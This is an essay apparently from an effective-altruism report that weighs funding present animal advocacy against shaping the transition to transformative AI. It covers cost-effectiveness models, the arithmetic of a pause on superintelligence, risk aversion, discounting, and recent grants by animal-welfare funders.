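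Dickens thinks ordinary advocacy has a real but small effect on society's future values. Persuading one person to become vegan, for example, helps many animals in the short term but changes those values only slightly. Corporate campaigns usually help more animals now, but a supermarket can change its egg supplier without changing its customers' views.

He guesses that advocacy aimed at AI's values is 100 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as conventional animal advocacy. This estimate seems to come from a rough model that compared the Animal Harm Benchmark with conventional advocacy only by their effect on a superintelligent AI's values towards animals. If so, the estimate leaves out the animals that conventional advocacy helps before the transition.

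Dickens called the model's inputs "extremely made-up". One of the people behind the benchmark told him that it had cost about a tenth of what he assumed, not counting earlier work or what AI companies would spend to adopt it. Correcting that input alone would make the benchmark look ten times as cost-effective. But if Dickens had overestimated each of four other steps by a factor of four, the benchmark's advantage would shrink by a factor of 256. In a similar calculation in 2016, he found that advocacy aimed at AI developers did worse than ordinary advocacy. He considers that result outdated, but the gap between the two answers suggests that neither is reliable.

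### What if the effect could go either way?

Vaintrob and West assume that later effects are as likely to be harmful as helpful when nobody can give a concrete reason to expect otherwise. Even a small departure from equal odds can matter a great deal. Let q be the chance that a project helps animals in the later period, and suppose it does as much harm when it backfires as good when it works. Its expected value is then (2q − 1) times the size of the effect. This is zero when q is 50%, however many animals are at stake, but 2% of the effect when q is 51%, which could be enormous.

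So even a slight reason for optimism would justify a great deal of work. Vaintrob and West think that for most projects nobody has such a reason. Jim Buhler goes further and doesn't think people should rely on any view of whether AGI that goes well for people will go well for animals. If, for example, every value of q from 40% to 60% is equally defensible, the expected value lies anywhere between −20% and +20% of the effect. A larger effect widens that range but doesn't show whether the expected value is positive or negative.

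People who share this doubt want a project to aim at a change that is good overall, and to bring it about without side effects that outweigh it. Suppose advocates wanted a rule that AI-designed ecosystems shouldn't consist mostly of species that produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early. The aim might be good, but advocates have nowhere near the influence to win such a rule, so the campaign's effects on the movement's reputation could matter more than its small chance of success. A rule written before any such ecosystem existed could also easily fail to achieve its aim.

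One reply is that present advocacy has the same problem. Changes in diet affect farmland, which affects vast numbers of soil animals in directions that nobody can predict. The doubt therefore favours present work only for people who count only the effects they can trace, such as hens leaving cages. Another reply is that research and savings don't commit anyone to a direction, so that choice can wait until the evidence improves. Dickens's 70% is meant as a reason to lean one way, but his calculation from the four futures includes the 50% he gives to today's methods, by which he means that he doesn't know.

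### What a pause would cost and buy

Dickens's top priority is to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. He thinks a pause would give advocates time to develop the other routes. He also thinks the alignment methods that take longest to work out look more likely to be good for animals. He guesses that a later superintelligence would treat animals better than an early one, but calls this highly uncertain.

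He takes his model as weak support for ranking a pause above work on aligning AI to animals. He already thought campaigning for a pause was better than extra alignment research, and in the model, animal work didn't look dramatically better than alignment research. But the ranking doesn't follow without an estimate of how much a pause campaign does for animals, which he doesn't give. If animal work does 2.7 times as much for animals as alignment research, a pause campaign has to do more than 2.7 times as much as alignment research to rank higher.

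A pause would also harm animals if the transition would have ended farming. Each year of delay would then add a year of farming at present numbers, or about 34 billion animal-years for land animals, 103 billion for fish and 230 billion for shrimps. A ten-year pause would add about 3.7 trillion animal-years in total. If farming would instead have continued past the transition until some fixed date, the delay would add nothing, because a year of farming before the transition would replace a year after it.

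The benefit is a lower chance of a long bad future. With m and L as before (the level of later suffering compared with today's, and the years it lasts), a pause of D years that lowers the chance of that future by Δp prevents an expected Δp × m × L years of today's suffering. It repays its cost if

Δp > D / (m × L)

The table gives the smallest cut in the chance, in percentage points, that would repay a pause when m is 1.

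| Length of pause | Bad future lasts 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 years | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30 years | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |

If the chance of the bad future is only 10%, a pause can't lower it by more than ten points, so a 30-year pause would add more suffering than it could prevent when that future would last just a century. Growth in farming also makes a pause worse. If farmed numbers grow by 2% a year, a pause from 2041 to 2051 adds about 15 years of suffering at today's level instead of 10. The chance that a campaign wins a pause doesn't change these thresholds, because it scales the added and prevented suffering equally, but it matters greatly to a donor deciding whether to fund the campaign.

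Dickens's views make a pause look bad for farmed animals. In *The future will be weirder than that*, he rules out a world with both transformative AI and factory farms. If he is right, a pause would keep farms open longer without lowering the chance that farming survives, which is already close to zero. Any benefit to animals would then have to come from a pause's effects on wild animals or animals on other planets.

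The answer also depends on what happens to animals if AI kills everyone. Dickens thinks such an AI would most likely leave animals better off than they are now, because it would end wild animal suffering, although it might also create suffering on a huge scale. He models this outcome as neither good nor bad. On that assumption, a pause that saves humanity also allows futures in which people treat animals badly.

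Suppose that without a pause there is a 12% chance of solving alignment with today's methods, which Dickens thinks are as likely to be bad for animals as good. The chances of a good and a bad future for animals are then 6% each. Now suppose, as a pure guess, that a ten-year pause raises the chance of solving alignment to 50%, with a deep solution that has an 80% chance of being good for animals. The chance of a good future rises to 40%, but the chance of a bad one also rises, to 10%.

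If good and bad futures each last a thousand years, and are as good or bad for animals as farm life is bad today, the pause adds 340 expected years of good lives and 40 of bad ones. Subtracting the bad years and the ten-year delay leaves animals with a gain equivalent to 290 good years. For someone who counts only suffering, the pause is instead a loss of 50 years. This calculation leaves out the effects on people, who are the main reason Dickens wants a pause. It also assumes that an AI that killed everyone would leave no suffering behind. If such an AI had a 13% chance of leaving a thousand years of suffering at today's level, the pause would break even for someone who counts only suffering, because it makes that AI less likely.

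## How should effort be divided between helping animals now and shaping the transition?

Work to shape the transition could do as much good as work that helps animals now, even if its effect were tiny. Using round, illustrative numbers, lowering the chance of a very bad world after the transition by 13 in 100 million does as much good as sparing a million animal-years every year until a transition in 2041. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and people who accept the arithmetic still disagree about whether to act on it. Most of the money that funders announced for animals in 2025 and 2026 went to advocacy that helps animals now.

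### What the next dollar changes

On the medium timeline, about 13% of expected farmed animal suffering falls before the transition if farming has a 10% chance of lasting another thousand years. A donor who could cut either period's suffering by the same proportion for the same money should choose the later period, which has nearly seven times as much, but the two cuts wouldn't cost the same. Farmed animals will live about 6 trillion animal-years before 2041, so a 1% cut means sparing 60 billion animal-years. That would cost $2 billion at 30 animal-years per dollar, which is roughly the estimate for Polish cage-free work after an allowance for AI, and campaigners almost certainly couldn't keep up that rate at such a scale. Nobody knows what a 1% cut in suffering after the transition would cost.

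It is easier to start from a budget. Suppose a budget spares k animal-years each year, starting after a delay of d years and stopping at the transition, T years away. In total it spares k(T − d). Suppose the same budget could instead lower the chance of a bad later outcome by ε (epsilon, the usual symbol for a small quantity), and that outcome would contain A animal-years. The expected saving is then ε × A. The two uses of the money do equal good when

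ε = k(T − d)/A

Let k be 1 million, roughly the number of hens that four national cage bans the size of Slovenia's would cover. The EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) credits a $28,500 grant with helping to ban cages for 270,000 hens there. Let the delay be two years. Let the bad outcome be 100 billion animals, about as many as there are farmed fish today, living badly for 1,000 years, so A is 10¹⁴ animal-years. On the medium timeline the present project spares 13 million animal-years, so the shift needed is 13 million divided by 10¹⁴, or 13 in 100 million. The table gives the shift needed, in chances per 100 million, for that outcome and for a shorter and a longer one.

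| How long the bad outcome lasts | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 30 | 130 | 330 |
| 1,000 years | 3 | 13 | 33 |
| 100,000 years | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The formula doesn't include the interim share, so doubling the number of animals on farms between now and 2041 would change ε only if it let the same budget reach more animals.

An early transition lowers the bar for shaping it, because present work has less time to help animals. But it also leaves less time to do the shaping, so if a grant's influence on the transition grows with the time it has, much of the effect of the date cancels out. The formula ignores any benefit of present work after the transition. Counting five extra years for a reform that might survive the transition, as Bollard's view of cage-free pledges implies, raises the medium figure from 13 to 18.

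### Why the number persuades some people and not others

Some people think this bar is low enough to favor work on the transition. At 30 animal-years per dollar, $1 million spent on hens improves 30 million animal-years. To match that, $1 million spent on the transition would have to lower the chance of the thousand-year outcome by 30 in 100 million. (This counts an improved year as equal to a spared one, which favors the hen campaign.) A billion dollars would have to lower it by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.97%. It is hard to believe that a billion dollars of competent work on how AI companies and governments treat animals would do less than that.

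Others see the same figures as a reason to distrust the method. A is an invented number, and making it a hundred times larger makes the bar a hundred times lower, so anyone can make work on the transition look better than any present project by describing a big enough disaster. The achievable shift is just as uncertain. If solving alignment costs $100 billion and Dickens's other guesses are right, $1 million spent on making AI good for animals lowers the chance of a bad outcome by about 430 in 100 million, fourteen times the bar. Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of how much $1 million raises the chance that civilisation survives is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is fifteen million times too small. The two estimates concern different aims, but the evidence on AI and animals doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

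### Risk and tiny probabilities

A donor to a cage-free campaign can be fairly sure of helping some hens, while one whose money shifts the odds of a better transition by 13 in 100 million can be nearly sure of achieving nothing. Many donors would turn down far better odds, such as a 5% chance of success, even when the expected value is higher. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion, and there are reasonable arguments for it. People have one working life and a limited amount to give, and they may fairly refuse to spend all of it on something that will almost certainly fail. They would also never find out if their plan had been a bad one.

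Donors who take this attitude protect their own record but can leave animals worse off. Suppose a million donors can each either spare one animal-year for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of sparing 5,000. If they all choose the sure thing, they spare a million animal-years in total. If they all gambled, about a thousand would succeed, and the total would be close to five million.

That example depends on the gambles being independent, like a thousand unconnected lawsuits. There will be only one transition, so everyone who works on it succeeds or fails together. Even a movement that lowered the chance of a bad outcome by one percentage point would have a 99% chance of having changed nothing, so pooling people's efforts doesn't remove the risk of making no difference. But people can also be risk-averse about what happens to animals, rather than about whether they make a difference.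 Someone who most wants to avoid the worst futures has an extra reason to work on the transition, since the worst futures come after it. Risk aversion can therefore support either choice, depending on which risk a person wants to avoid.

A separate worry is that estimates of tiny probabilities are unreliable. Nobody has a method for telling 13 in 100 million from 13 in 100 billion, or from zero, and a person who acts on such figures will tend to follow whoever claims the largest stakes. Philosophers illustrate this with an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him enormously. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

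Defenders of the arithmetic can reply that a small change in a large probability is different from a small probability. The bad outcome in the example might have a 10% chance of happening, which few people would ignore. The change is small because the budget is small. If a billion dollars lowers the chance by 0.03 percentage points, each of the thousand $1 million grants in that total lowers it by 30 in 100 million. A donor who ignored changes of that size would turn down every grant while approving of the total. Ignoring small probabilities makes more sense for outcomes that are themselves unlikely, such as chicken farms around other stars. The reply doesn't address the other half of the worry, though, because the effect of the billion dollars is also a guess.

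### Direction, duty and time

The formula assumes that the work pushes in the right direction. Suppose a project will certainly move the chance of the bad outcome by one in a million, but nobody is sure which way. On the medium timeline, it matches the present project only if it is at least 56.5% likely to help. If it moves the chance by one in 100,000, it needs to be only 50.65% likely to help. People who share Jim Buhler's doubts about the direction of such effects reply that nobody can justify even the 0.65 percentage points above 50%. A larger A doesn't help them, because they don't know whether the effect is good or bad. But the same doubt applies to present campaigns, which also have large side effects in unknown directions, as the earlier discussion of soil animals showed.

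Many animal advocates would reject the calculation because they think people owe something to the animals now suffering at human hands, and that this obligation doesn't shrink because more animals might suffer later. A passer-by who sees a child drowning shouldn't walk on to fund research on water safety. Future animals may never exist, and which ones do depends on choices people make in the meantime, so it is hard to say which animals a duty would be owed to.

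Animals' short lives are a problem for the view that we have a special duty to animals alive now. If a campaign takes two years to change anything, almost all the hens, broilers and shrimp it helps will hatch after the donor gives the money. A strict duty to present animals would favour rescue, veterinary care and better handling on the way to slaughter over most of what charities do. Defenders can instead argue that people today are responsible for today's farms because they run them and pay for them, whereas they aren't responsible in the same way for what someone else does in 2300. That argument is better, but it also applies to decisions people are making now about AI, because they would be responsible for the effects on animals.

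The last reason to favor helping animals now is that later lives may count for less. Most people care more about their children than about distant descendants, and some think a moral theory should respect that. A discount for time alone lowers the value even of suffering that is certain to happen, unlike a discount for the chance that farming will have ended by a given year, which is a matter of fact. On the medium timeline, discounting for time raises the bar for shaping the transition from 13 in 100 million to about 140 at 1% a year, 480 at 3% and 2,700 at 10%. Even the last figure is only about one in 37,000. Discounting therefore greatly weakens the case for the later period, but reverses it only if the achievable shift is also very small.

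Discounting suffering only because it comes later is also hard to defend, since later pain hurts just as much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one animal-year now counts for as much as more than 20,000 animal-years a thousand years from now. Uncertainty about what we can change in the future is a better reason to favour the present.

### Five practical answers

Advocates have proposed several ways of dividing the work. Each suits some dates better than others.

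| Answer | Suits a transition | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on long timelines | around 2061, or never | An early transition leaves the work unfinished |
| Pick fast interventions | between 2031 and 2041, if nobody can shape it | A late transition makes slower work look far better |
| Divide work by comparative advantage | at an unknown date | People may mistake what they enjoy for what they do best |
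| Save money for later | around 2041 or after | Money may have little influence by then |
| Choose work that pays in both periods | at any date | The work may do little in either |

**Betting on long timelines.** Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He gives it only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which leaves plenty of room for projects that start slowly and grow, such as new research fields and organisations. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities, has since passed 10,000 members. The nearest equivalent for animals is probably the study of wild animal welfare, which could be much larger by 2045 if somebody keeps it going.

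Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against an early date, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and started to bet on it. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagreed and thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because work planned for an early date tends to stay useful if the date slips, while work planned for a late date is less likely to be useful if the transition comes early. This seems only partly true of animal work. A stunner bought for 2028 is still worth having in 2040, but a campaign rushed to fit a five-year horizon may skip legislation that would have protected far more animals by 2040.

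Vaintrob and West warn that the worlds in which long-term work has time to succeed may also be bad for animal advocacy. If a nuclear war has stalled AI, for example, it may have stalled advocacy too. Still, a donor may be able to do a lot in a world where the outlook for farmed animals is bleak. If farms carry on for a century, a cage ban can cover hens for that whole time. Some advocates overlook this when they argue that only worlds with transformative AI are worth planning for because the outlook without it is so bleak.

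**Picking fast interventions.** This is the natural choice for anyone who thinks we can't influence the later period, and it avoids most of the arguments about tiny probabilities. A short timeline is a reason to choose fast present work over slow present work. On its own, it isn't a reason to choose fast work over shaping the transition, because shaping has the lowest bar to clear when timelines are short. Fast work may also stay valuable after powerful AI arrives. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* points out that it is unclear how, or how quickly, an AI aligned with people would end factory farming, even if it cared about animals.

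**Dividing by comparative advantage.** Dickens thinks a community shouldn't put all its effort into preparing for one future, but that individuals usually do better to specialise because people keep improving at most kinds of work throughout their careers. The same goes for small donors, who give too little to use up the best opportunities in either period and so gain no expected value by splitting their money.

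A community as a whole gains from splitting its money between the two, but by less than people tend to assume. Suppose the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money does twice the good. If shaping the transition is twice as productive as present advocacy at equal funding, the best split is four to one. If it is ten times as productive, the best split is a hundred to one. Since estimates of that ratio differ by far more than a factor of ten, diminishing returns can't justify anything close to an even split. An even split needs a different reason, such as giving weight both to duties towards present animals and to expected value, and accepting that the two can't be measured in a common unit. Coefficient Giving has long divided its money among moral outlooks in roughly this way.

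The best date to plan for can also depend on what a person has to offer. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It argues that experienced people who can start at once should focus on 2027, because skilled labour will be scarce, while funders should focus nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. It tentatively recommends that work on improving the future, as opposed to preventing an AI takeover, focus on about 2045, when a takeover is less likely to make that work pointless. Helping animals falls into this last category. But the note also predicts that people who care about AI safety will lose influence over AI projects as time passes, and the same may happen to animal advocates who have friends at AI companies today.

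**Saving.** Suppose savings grow by 7% a year after inflation, and a dollar spent after the transition does as much good as a dollar spent now if money still has influence. Saving then beats spending now if the chance that money will still have influence is above 71% for a transition in 2031, 36% for 2041 and 9% for 2061. The threshold falls with later dates because savings have longer to grow. Shares in AI companies might return much more than 7% a year if AI succeeds, which would lower all three thresholds.

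It is harder to guess what the dollar could buy. In a footnote to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris relays an argument that advocates should build up people and reserves for now, because campaigns will become more cost-effective as the world gets richer and meat substitutes get cheaper. He isn't sure he agrees, because the present may be an unusually good time to influence what follows. And if better treatment becomes so cheap that companies adopt it unprompted, the saved money would pay for changes that would have happened anyway. Saving works best for problems that wealth won't fix by itself, such as wild animals' suffering or laws that keep farms going.

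Harris's more modest reason for reserves is that a charity with money in the bank can act quickly at a decisive moment without first persuading its funders. This requires reserves covering a year or two of spending, but no theory about the world after the transition.

**Some projects help animals both before and after the transition.** Such a project can do more good than one focused on a single period, even if it achieves only half as much in each. On the medium timeline, a campaign that spares 500,000 animal-years a year and also lowers the chance of the bad outcome by 7 in 100 million is worth 13.5 million animal-years, against 13 million for the original project. Max Taylor used this test in *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* to pick work that would be useful whenever AGI came, or if it never did. Good relations with AI companies give advocates credibility even if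 AGI takes decades, and factories for meat substitutes help animals with or without AGI.

Editing Wikipedia is another example. Anima International thinks an edit that survives will almost certainly end up in AI training data, and people read it too. Other editors quickly remove anything unsupported or slanted, so the useful work is making the pages on animal welfare accurate and well sourced. Some advocates make a similar claim about any campaign that gets into the news.

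However, the best project for hens in 2030 is unlikely to also be the best for whatever animals exist in 2200. Almost any charity can claim that its campaigns have some effect on the text AI learns from, so the test is whether it can name something it would do differently because of the period after the transition.

### What funders and groups have done

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder discussed here, has rethought its work on people's health in response to transformative AI more visibly than its work on animals. In June 2026, its programme officer Deena Mousa announced a call for proposals in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026), arguing that global health philanthropy had assumed the future would resemble the past. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists the funding as $10 to 30 million. Four months earlier, the foundation's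 farm animal programme had offered about $7 million for technologies and prototypes that reduce the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter (Coefficient Giving, 2026). This is present advocacy, though some of it will be slow to help fish because prototypes must first be installed.

Coefficient Giving has funded work on AI and animals through a small pool shared with The Navigation Fund and Stray Dog Institute. *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals* (Xia and Taylor, 2026) announced just over $300,000 for between five and twenty projects, with grants of $10,000 to $50,000. Xia and Taylor called the fund experimental and put learning first. Their examples include AI training for charity staff, meetings between advocates and AI experts, and studies of how AI might make it possible to farm new species. None of the examples concerns the values of AI models. Much of the fund would therefore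 equip advocates for their present work, with a possible benefit later. By comparison, the *Farm Animal Welfare* grants that Coefficient Giving made under its former name, Open Philanthropy, include $1.7 million to a single Turkish farm animal charity.

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities to donors, has continued to focus on helping animals now in the grants it has publicised. Its *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) reports a payment of about $1.9 million to its recommended charities in February, the second largest since the fund began in 2017. The charities listed in *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) include groups working on farmed animals in Brazil, Spain and Turkey. *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients* lists smaller grants to projects such as cage-free duck farming in Indonesia and research on farmed fish in the Philippines and Vietnam.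 Xia and Taylor both work in the movement, Taylor at ACE, but they ran the AI fund in a personal capacity.

The EA Animal Welfare Fund mixes grants that are likely to succeed with long shots, and it specialises in some areas as long as good funders cover the rest. Dividing work by comparative advantage in this way depends on funders telling one another when they change course. If every fund assumes that another is covering the transition, it will go unfunded.

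Anima International is one of two groups that have moved further into AI work. It still campaigns for hens, but in 2026 it launched an Animal Welfare Alignment Team after exploring the subject since 2024. The team works on training data, tests of how models treat animals, regulation, and persuading AI companies to give their models real values instead of plain obedience. It draws on the organisation's long experience with companies and legislators. Anima International now does both kinds of work, with specialists in each.

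Sentient Futures trains people rather than doing the usual kind of present-day advocacy. It runs an online course, a residency in San Francisco and an eight-week incubator, which had 39 mentors in early 2026. The *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* (2026) presented 20 early projects on AI and animals, including one that tried to measure language models' actual views on animal welfare. In *Funding compute/API costs for Incubator projects*, the group asked for money for the computing costs of projects that bring concern for nonhuman welfare into AI safety work.

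Animal Charity Evaluators' *2025 ACE Year in Review* reports raising $3.4 million in eleven months, and the EA Animal Welfare Fund gave out $4.2 million in 2025. When these sums and the $7 million for fish are combined with the pooled AI fund, the AI fund makes up about 2% of the total. This comparison is rough because it leaves out Anima International's team and most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and some of the Animal Welfare Fund's grants may concern AI. Dickens estimated that work on making AI consider animals also received a small share, less than 5%, of the resources devoted to AI safety.

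So little money might mean that the next dollar would do an unusual amount of good, or that there is not yet much to spend it on. Xia and Taylor expected enough strong applications to use about $500,000, which was $200,000 more than they had. A donor with $50,000 could have filled a quarter of that gap, while one with $10 million would have had to spend most of it on other work, or pay to bring new people and organisations into the field.
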